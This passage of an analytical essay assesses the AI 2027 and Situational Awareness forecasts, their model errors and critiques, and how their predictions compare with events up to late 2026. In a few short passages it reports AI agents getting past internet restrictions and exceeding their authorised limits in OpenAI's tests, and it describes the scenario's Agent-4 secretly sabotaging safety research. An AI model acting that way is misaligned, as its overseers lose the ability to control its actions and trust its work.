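The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI becomes as good as the company's median researcher after ten years' worth of research, and as good as the best after another five. That second step multiplies total research by 1.5. They defined a superintelligent researcher as being twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, measured in doublings, so total research must then grow by a further factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Multiplying 15 years by 2.25 gives almost 34, which is 19 more than the 15 already done. If the step from median to best took ten years instead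 of five, the same method would give 60. Their 80% interval is 2.3 to 380 years, which reflects how little anyone knows about this.

The multipliers have somewhat more evidence, though not much. For the superhuman coder, the authors multiplied several guesses, such as a 1.5- to 3-fold gain from giving the most important project all the chips whenever it needs them. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they rejected as too high. They used 25 instead, because two calculations based on surveys gave 24 and 26.

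Those surveys were very small. Six AI safety researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, eight of the authors' friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared the best researchers with typical ones, and a third survey had five respondents. Both calculations also use the comparison of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If multiplying guesses produced an implausible answer for the researcher, the estimate of 5 for the coder, which came from the same method, deserves less confidence too.

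### titotal's case against the curve

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines supplement after reading its code. titotal mainly objected to the accelerating curve. Many curves grow faster than steady doubling, but the supplement uses one that always reaches infinity, and it sets r at 10% with no uncertainty.

The choice of an accelerating trend makes the starting value almost irrelevant. A Reddit user changed the present horizon in the code from 15 minutes of human work to 15 nanoseconds. An AI that limited would obviously not be four years from replacing programmers, yet the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The lower starting point requires 36 extra doublings, but in the accelerating case these delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months.

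Lifland replied that the chance of acceleration depends on the current horizon, so anyone who lowers the horizon should also lower that chance. This is reasonable, because his argument about shared skills applies mainly to long tasks. But the original code did not link the two. The test therefore shows that in almost half of the simulations, the forecasters' choice of curve affected the date much more than METR's measurement did.

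titotal then compared the curves with the past. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. The supplement's typical curves matched the earlier data less well than either, partly because AI assistance made them steeper. Even the case labelled "exponential" accelerated once the code added this assistance. With so few points, titotal preferred METR's own choice of a plain exponential.

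For the second method, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, assuming it would level off well above the best human's score. titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead and got about 0.5, which AI had almost reached. Lifland rightly rejected this fit because the benchmark's own reference solutions score 1.0. But titotal also found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. It used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, which Lifland said the curve had informed. It is reasonable for forecasters to use their judgement, but readers who saw the curve would naturally have thought the result came from it.

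A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with actual simulations and agreed that it was not representative.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. One of their arguments for acceleration had been that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. They withdrew it because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. They also accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench. But they thought it useful to estimate even factors nobody has data on, and challenged critics to produce a better model. Lifland's corrected models still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He said that even someone certain that doublings would not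 accelerate by themselves should put the chance above 10%.

titotal declined to offer another forecast and recommended plans that work under great uncertainty. The critique ends with six curves that arguably fit the data, on which a superhuman coder arrives in under a year, in ten years, or never. This is a strong argument against trusting the supplement to distinguish 2027 from 2033. It does much less to show that 2027 was implausible, since most of titotal's curves also cross the threshold within a decade.

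### The error that moved the dates

Revising a different assumption, about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, eventually moved the authors' dates most. Peter Johnson had pointed to the problem before titotal's critique appeared. In May 2025 Lifland made several changes that Johnson had suggested or inspired. The most important took better account of diminishing returns, and by itself delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model and eight months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Together, the changes moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

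Lifland explained the mistake to Filan. Suppose an AI would double the pace of research if a company had it today. In the original model, a company with this AI would always progress at twice today's pace. But by the time the AI exists, researchers will have made the easier discoveries, so progress will be less than twice as fast as it is now. An AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve almost nothing if algorithms were close to their limit by the time it existed.

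The code also contained a simpler error, which the authors disclosed in December 2025. It was supposed to increase only the part of the multiplier above 1, because a multiplier of 1 means no help from AI. Halfway from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the intended formula gives

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.87,

but the code calculated

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 3.06.

Correcting the formula moved the median about nine months later. The error also explains why titotal, running the original formula backwards, found a multiplier of about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing research down. The intended formula never gives a multiplier below 1.

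AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, replaced both supplements with a single model. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but does not have to be 30 times faster and more numerous. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still relies on METR's time horizons, but they now grow with effective compute instead of calendar time, so the trend slows if investment slows and speeds up if AI makes research faster.

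The authors pushed back their median date for full coding automation by three to five years. They attributed most of the shift to better modelling of AI's contribution to research, which they said had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085.

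Meanwhile, Lifland had become more confident in the assumption that titotal criticised most. He now gave a 90% chance, up from 45%, that each doubling would take less time than the last, though with a wide range for how quickly the doubling times would shrink. The later dates therefore don't reflect a concession to titotal about the shape of the curve. They support Johnson's criticism more directly than titotal's, and suggest that a model with many guessed parameters can be badly wrong in parts that few people examine.

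### Can research feed back on software alone?

The takeoff supplement assumes that the company gets no additional chips for training, so all progress after the superhuman coder comes from better software. Algorithms can improve immediately, whereas new chips take a long time to design and manufacture.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far makes the AI's research labour four times as valuable, which is two doublings in value. The next doubling in value then requires 1.41 times as much new research as the last one did, but the AI does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 29% less time. The calculation is the same as for time horizons, with r = 0.29, and all further doublings fit into about 3.4 times the length of the next one. If each doubling of research yields only half a doubling in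 value, the loop slows down, because the next doubling in value requires four times as much new research as the last one and takes twice as long.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case in 2025 had a return of about four doublings, which they noted was at the high end of Tom Davidson's calculations. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was two. According to AI Futures Project, his later analysis with Houlden for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), looks mainly at how the computing power AI needs to reach a given performance has fallen over time. The advantage of this approach is that it uses a historical record. But companies' chip supplies grew over the same period, so it is hard to tell from the record what researchers would have achieved without more chips.

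The main objection to a software-only explosion is that additional researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. The supplement accepts part of this objection. It estimates, from its small survey adjusted for the greater computing needs of leading companies, that cutting computing power to a tenth would slow research to 40% of its previous pace. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, so the supplement credits them with a speed-up of 7, not 30. But a survey about losing 90% of one's chips is weak evidence about a workforce thousands of times larger than today's.

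The December model explicitly limits how much coding alone can speed up research. Lifland told Filan that with unlimited coding labour but no improvement in the choice of experiments, research might go about 15 times as fast and then stop accelerating. A rapid explosion would have to come mostly from *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. If taste doubles, the same experiments yield twice as much.

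In the model, each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste by M orders of magnitude and requires β orders of magnitude more accumulated research. The loop accelerates if M is greater than β. For example, suppose a tenfold gain makes taste three times as good. If each gain needs twice as much research as the previous one, it takes two-thirds as long. If it needs five times as much, it takes 1.7 times as long.

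Nobody has measured M well. The forecasters estimate it from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability in other fields. They estimate β by fitting the model to past progress. They also expect AI to become at least 1,000 times better than people at choosing experiments, mainly because they see no sharp diminishing returns among the best human researchers. That is a huge extrapolation, since people differ from one another by only a few times.

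Research taste is a good answer to the claim that a shortage of chips makes an explosion impossible, but it doesn't remove the shortage. People acquire taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and if AI must do the same, the supply of chips will also limit how fast its taste improves. titotal was confident that a software-only explosion would not work, but did not argue for this in the critique.

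In some of the authors' simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the feedback loop stalls until the company gets more chips. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years. The takeoff in *AI 2027* took less than a year, which was close to the median forecast at publication. Lifland's forecast starts from an easier milestone, which accounts for some of the difference, but a takeoff that quick had clearly become one of the faster possibilities. Kokotajlo trusted the model's forecasts of takeoff less than its forecasts of when automated coding would arrive.

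### The likeliest year and the cost of detail

The forecasts also show why the most likely year is a poor summary. In Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps model, 2027 was the most likely year for a superhuman coder, but the median was December 2028. The distribution is lopsided because the coder could arrive decades later than expected but only a little earlier. When titotal removed AI's contribution to research from the simulation, the median moved four years later, but the most likely year did not change. Another reader who ran the code got a delay of a little over two years. Johnson's corrections moved the original median by 15 months but left 2027 tied with 2028 as the most likely year. The year in the title could therefore remain the most likely one despite large changes in the forecast, so the fact that it did is weak evidence that the forecast was right.

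Adding a step to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. The size of the drop depends on how closely the steps are linked. Ten steps at 80% each have an 11% chance of all happening if they are independent, and an 80% chance if they always happen or fail together. The true figure for a story like *AI 2027* lies somewhere between, because its steps are not independent. Lifland told Filan that if automating coding turns out to require little additional computing power and research, the later milestones probably will too.

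The forecasters' own estimates give a rough idea of how unlikely the full scenario was. Lifland's corrected models gave at most a 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The takeoff forecast put the chance of superintelligence by December 2027 at somewhat less than half, even if the coder arrived that March. Together these suggest at most a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario. Lifland gave the AIs' particular goals a 10% to 20% chance, which lowers the chance of both the pace and the goals to about 4% at most, before counting the theft, the leak or the vote.

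Lifland accepts this trade-off. He told Filan that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific account gives others something to disagree with and improve. For example, a reader who expects several leading companies can change that part and work out what else would be different.

This is a good defence of writing the story if readers judge its parts separately, but a weaker defence of presenting the whole as a best guess. People tend to find a detailed story more convincing than its outline, even though the added detail can only make it less likely. The supplements also benefited from being open to correction. titotal could discover from the published code that the simulation did not use its own RE-Bench curve.

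## How the predictions compare with events up to late 2026

By October 2026, *AI 2027* had been public for 18 months and "Situational Awareness" for 28. The most alarming events in both texts happen in 2027 or later, so only their predictions about the lead-up can be checked so far.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It expressed each quantitative result as a percentage of the story's pace, so something that takes three months in the story and six in reality scores 50%. The team averaged the results within categories, such as computing power, and then across categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average, and the team settled on roughly 65%. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

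Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average by category because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is reasonable, but the averaging method alone can move the date of full coding automation from May 2027 to April 2028. For this calculation, the team dates full coding automation in the story to January 2027, 21 months after publication. Those 21 months become 25 at 84% of the predicted pace and 36 at 58%.

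The individual predictions in *AI 2027* varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes bugs in real software. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

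Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of that miss. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%.

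METR's time horizons at 80% success were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team shared at publication, which contained an error. The simulation is the fairer test of the model, though readers who saw the graph could fairly judge the forecast by the published curve.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% and summarized it as 75%. At that pace, coding automation would arrive around August 2027 and superintelligence near the end of 2028. But the team had also stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the new figure doesn't by itself show that progress sped up during 2026.

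The team also named markers to watch at the end of 2026. The commercial markers were diverging by October. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed *AI 2027*'s figure for the leading company by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was higher still in late September, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). OpenAI was also seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters.

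| Marker | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Latest figure by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | $65–70 billion, from unnamed sources |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion, sought by OpenAI |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | At 50% success, at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |
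| Speed-up of algorithmic progress | 1.9 times | Estimates disagree |

*AI 2027* did worse on politics and public opinion. In its chapter "China Wakes Up", China's government consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026. The team concluded that this had not happened, though it did not claim to be expert on China. The scenario's largest quantitative error was predicting that AI would become more prominent in the public's mind, since the survey the team had chosen showed no increase. The scenario also puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while the team estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario was about right on the lead over the best Chinese models, which it put at six months, compared with about seven by Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

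Kokotajlo's 2021 post was also more accurate in its technical claims than in its social ones. That is a reason to trust *AI 2027* less on governments and committees than on coding agents.

Security at the real labs also lagged behind the scenario. By this point in AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The team doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents, though the team thought their protection of model weights alone might be better.

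### The revised dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Most of the reasons concerned METR's data. New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision.

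Both men's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task also moved earlier by about a year and a half. In an interview that evidently predates this revision, Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 at publication to 2030. The April revision therefore put Kokotajlo within about a year of his original median.

The next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project now had three ways of forecasting the automated coder, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the last, Kokotajlo assumed a current speed-up of 2 times, a required speed-up of 20 times, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028.

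He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but conceded that they might still have been biased. Lifland again set his own forecast later than the model's. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, down from the model's 70%.

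These dates are now conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. A government order or a voluntary pause could delay an automated coder without making the forecasts wrong, so anyone scoring them later will have to decide how much of any delay had technical causes.

### How much AI speeds up research

*AI 2027* puts the progress multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026 and about 1.9 at the end of the year. Nobody has measured the multiplier directly. The available figures measure the length of tasks, the speed of programmers or the share of work that AI does, and most come from companies that sell AI.

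METR is an independent organisation, but its time horizons measure what a model can do on a test, not how much faster a company works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, and describes anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. *AI 2027*'s marker for the end of 2026 is about 120 hours at 80% success, a stricter standard. METR would need longer tasks to tell whether a model had met it.

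Before reaching that limit, horizons grew fast enough to surprise people with no stake in the scenario. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the year's 50% horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

Experiments with programmers have found much smaller effects. When METR randomly allowed or forbade open-source developers to use early-2025 AI tools, tasks took longer with the tools. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to risk having to work without it.

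The first of these studies is the main reason that *AI 2027* scored so poorly on research speed. The AI Futures Project explained that it published the scenario before seeing the study, and so overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. One of the graders commented on Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected this lower starting point, not slower improvement. If that is right, the multiplier is lower than predicted but may be rising about as fast as expected.

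Anthropic's surveys of its own staff suggest much larger gains. In September 2025, the median estimate was that Claude made coding 1.25 times as fast. By April 2026, with Mythos Preview, the average estimate was 4 times as fast. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate their own speed. The AI Futures Project correctly argued that a constant bias would not hide the trend, but enthusiasm for a new model could make the bias grow.

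Even an accurate figure of 4 would not mean a progress multiplier of 4, because faster coding does not make experiments run faster. When an earlier Anthropic survey gave a median of 2 for coding, the AI Futures Project concluded that research as a whole was speeding up by much less.

Anthropic published a broader measure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast overall. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, since the work it leads still takes time.

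The same month, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This is probably the most useful of the company figures, because a company that benefits from impressive models has little reason to understate their effect. The finding rules out the later stages of *AI 2027* but does little to contradict the stage the story had reached. The story's multiplier of 1.9 applies only to algorithms and would make AI as a whole improve about 1.45 times as fast, so a company exactly on the story's schedule would not see its overall progress double in 2026.

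In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both defined this goal and judged that it had been met. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. The system resembles OpenBrain's Agent-1 in *AI 2027*, which needs careful management, more than Agent-2, which builds experiments almost as well as the best engineers.

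If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, models should be improving faster. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 since 2024. A research speed multiplier of 1.5 that began in this period would have raised the rate to between 17.5 and 19 points. Two models are too few to rule out a multiplier of that size, but one well above 2 would be hard to reconcile with the index. The multiplier in late 2026 is probably between 1, meaning no acceleration, and the story's 1.9.

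### How long companies kept models to themselves

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research for months while the public has older models. Claude Mythos Preview is the best real comparison because the dates of its first internal use and its announcement are both known. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. That is about half the low end of Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. With a multiplier of 1.5, a lab would make about nine weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress in the six weeks before the announcement.

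But Anthropic restricted access to the model after announcing it, so most customers still had older models and the gap continued for them beyond 7 April. *AI 2027* mostly does not separate knowing about a model from having access to it, because OpenBrain keeps both from the public. In this case, outsiders learned about the model well before most of them could use it.

Survey answers show that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for coding during those weeks. At least one outside organisation, METR, also had early access and evaluated the model in March, whereas OpenBrain shows Agent-2 only to selected officials. But METR did not publish its result until May, and a one-month delay in reporting would matter much more if the model were speeding up research tenfold.

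Earlier releases suggest similarly short gaps between internal use and public release. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading noted that Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and guessed that customers were getting the best coding agents about a month after the company did. If Opus 4.6 did not exist when Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic used it privately for at most 73 days. These short gaps are consistent with the close race between companies.

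OpenAI has been more secretive about the model behind its claimed proof of a Millennium Prize problem in September, though it publicised the model itself. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts that the model had written, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Outsiders can check the mathematics, but they cannot learn from it whether the model also does AI research at OpenAI, or how much faster that research now goes. The model must also have existed for some time before its first proof appeared, so the announcements give only a minimum for how long it has been in use.

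OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra internal for a different reason. It had planned to release the model in October, but Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do during OpenAI's tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

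OpenBrain cites safety as a reason to withhold Agent-2 but keeps using it internally, whereas OpenAI restricted internal work as well. After an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI lost research time to the pause, so safety is a more credible motive here than in the story. The pause also resembles OpenBrain's behaviour in the slowdown ending more than in the race ending, though outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how complete it was.

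These cases don't support the picture of a company hiding its best model for half a year to speed up its research. But they happened when AI was speeding up research by perhaps 1.5 times at most. *AI 2027* argues that the incentive to keep a model private grows as this speedup increases, and these companies have not yet faced the stronger incentive.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Aschenbrenner's spending projections have held up best. The *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness* predicted that "many trillions of dollars" would go into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Even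 if their spending stayed at the 2026 level, it would total about $4 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Some of this spending is not for AI, but the projection no longer looks extravagant.

The power capacity of the largest cluster was also close to his projection. He projected about one gigawatt in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. He projected roughly ten times as much by 2028, and one data centre of the right size in 2026 is weak evidence about whether utilities can supply one ten times larger two years later. It is also too early to judge his claim that AI would raise US electricity production by tens of percent by the end of the decade.

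Aschenbrenner sketched a single large technology company earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Actual revenue fell somewhat short, with Anthropic at an annual rate of about $65 billion at the end of July. If the reports are accurate, Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed $100 billion by September, so his sketch was roughly right for the industry, although it was months early for a single company.

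Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used to train the largest models to keep growing about threefold a year, but that growth may have slowed. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though it stressed that it was very unsure because companies disclose so little. If the guess was right, models improved through 2025 without a substantially larger training run. That would support the part of Aschenbrenner's argument about unhobbling and better algorithms, which he found hardest to quantify, and weaken the part about ever-larger training runs.

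It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's date for AGI. He thought it plausible that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and OpenAI has set itself a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. His date is probably somewhat early, since OpenAI has every reason to be optimistic and is still aiming for a few months later, but he would have been far closer than most people in 2024. Others are more sceptical. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%. That estimate uses an earlier deadline and a different definition, so it does not apply directly to Aschenbrenner's forecast.

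Aschenbrenner expected a "government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 (quoted in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). No such project exists yet, but Washington has become much more involved in other ways. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump then chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

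The new force's name sounds like something from Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the accord leaves the companies separate, privately owned and responsible for their own research. He was right that officials would come to treat superintelligence as a matter for the president, but his prediction that they would take over building it has not come true.

### Results still to come

The AI Futures Project did not expect to know by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. The date also matters less than the central claim of *AI 2027*, that automating AI research makes progress accelerate sharply. That claim could be right even if the acceleration happens in 2030. Another year without an automated coder would mainly be evidence about timing. If a company automated nearly all of its coding and experiments, and independent measures of its models were still rising at the old rate a year later,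 that would be strong evidence against the feedback loop.

The scenario's account of secrecy also implies that private use of new models should last longer, or at least hide much more progress, as the multiplier rises. The account would look wrong if companies still announced new models within six weeks when AI was making research five times as fast. A company that used such a model on its own research for six months before telling anyone would confirm it, although outsiders would learn of this late.

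Hidden misalignment is the hardest prediction to score. The agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 did so in ways their developers noticed, while Agent-4 in AI 2027 conceals deliberate sabotage. A confirmed case of a model secretly doing poor safety research would support the scenario. Finding no such case would be weak evidence against it, because a model good at concealment would leave the same record as an honest one.

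"Situational Awareness" predicts AI that can do a researcher's job by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner gave no probability, so missing that date by a few months would not show that he was badly wrong. A sustained research speed-up near tenfold would support his argument about the intelligence explosion, while fully automated researchers left mostly idle by a lack of chips would count against it. He was much less guarded in predicting a US government AI project, and that forecast will have failed if no such project exists by the end of 2028, whatever the merits of his reasons for wanting one.

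## How "Situational Awareness" reached Washington, and the Manhattan Project comparison

Aschenbrenner both predicted and argued for a government AGI project, so he had good reason to seek out the people who could start it. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, compares his essays to the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat. Unlike the telegram, which Kennan sent to the State Department, Aschenbrenner's essays were free for anyone to read online.

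### From a website to the capital

Aschenbrenner published the *Situational Awareness* essays on 4 June 2024 and discussed them for about four hours on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The encyclopaedia entry *Leopold Aschenbrenner* cites a 15 June column by John Naughton in *The Observer*, with a headline that described AI as the next Manhattan Project. Later that month Axios summarised the 165 pages in ten points and cautioned that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from existing chatbots. The essays had reached national-security readers by 2 August, when *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned their assumptions in Lawfare.

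Ivanka Trump, whose father was then running for president, recommended the essays on social media that autumn. Goldman reports her praise, and the newsletter *Panda vs. Eagle* mentions that she had reshared them "on Wednesday". The newsletter is undated, but it discusses OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, and refers to a November meeting as upcoming. Ivanka Trump had advised her father in his first term but held no office in 2024, and her post is not evidence that he or his staff read the essays.

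Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Goldman that he had expected a general or a national-security official to read "Situational Awareness" and conclude that it "requires action". An AI governance expert told her that the ideas were already widely held inside the leading companies and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. If so, an official who repeats those ideas may have heard them from a company executive rather than read them in the paper.

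The best evidence that a text reached an official is the official's own statement, followed by a citation in an official document, a journalist's report, and finally an inference from similar ideas. Vice President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, but most of the evidence that "Situational Awareness" reached officials is weaker than that.

| Claimed contact | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
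|---|---|---|
| Ivanka Trump praised and reshared the essays | Her own post, described in two places | She recommended them while out of office |
| Policymakers and national-security officials passed them around | Reporting by Goldman, without names | Officials probably read them, but which ones is unknown |
| Aschenbrenner talks privately with policymakers | Reporting by Goldman, without names or dates | He has access, with no known effect on a decision |
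| A congressional commission took its AGI proposal from him | Inference from timing and similar ideas | Influence is possible but undocumented |

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The Commission submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024, five and a half months after Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness". In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

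They proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence procurement system, to items that AI development needs. A supplier has to fill DX-rated orders before its other orders, so the programme could get chips or electrical transformers ahead of other buyers, but the rating does not let the government seize a company.

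The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. Congress would therefore be paying for a race without a clear definition of its goal.

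The chapter contains much evidence that China competes hard in AI, but hardly any that it is racing to AGI. USCC judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. It also cited Alibaba's chairman, who thought Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind American ones. Some analysts thought the gap was smaller, because by June 2024 two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by some measures.

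The military evidence concerns narrower kinds of AI. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38% of these and intelligence and surveillance systems for 17%. A drone that recognises a ship could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, but it doesn't need to outperform people at every cognitive task. USCC warned that these figures were old and covered only unclassified purchases.

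One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that he co-chaired the February 2024 hearing on which the chapter draws. But the chapter's discussion of AI does not support his claim. It describes a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is a broad industrial goal.

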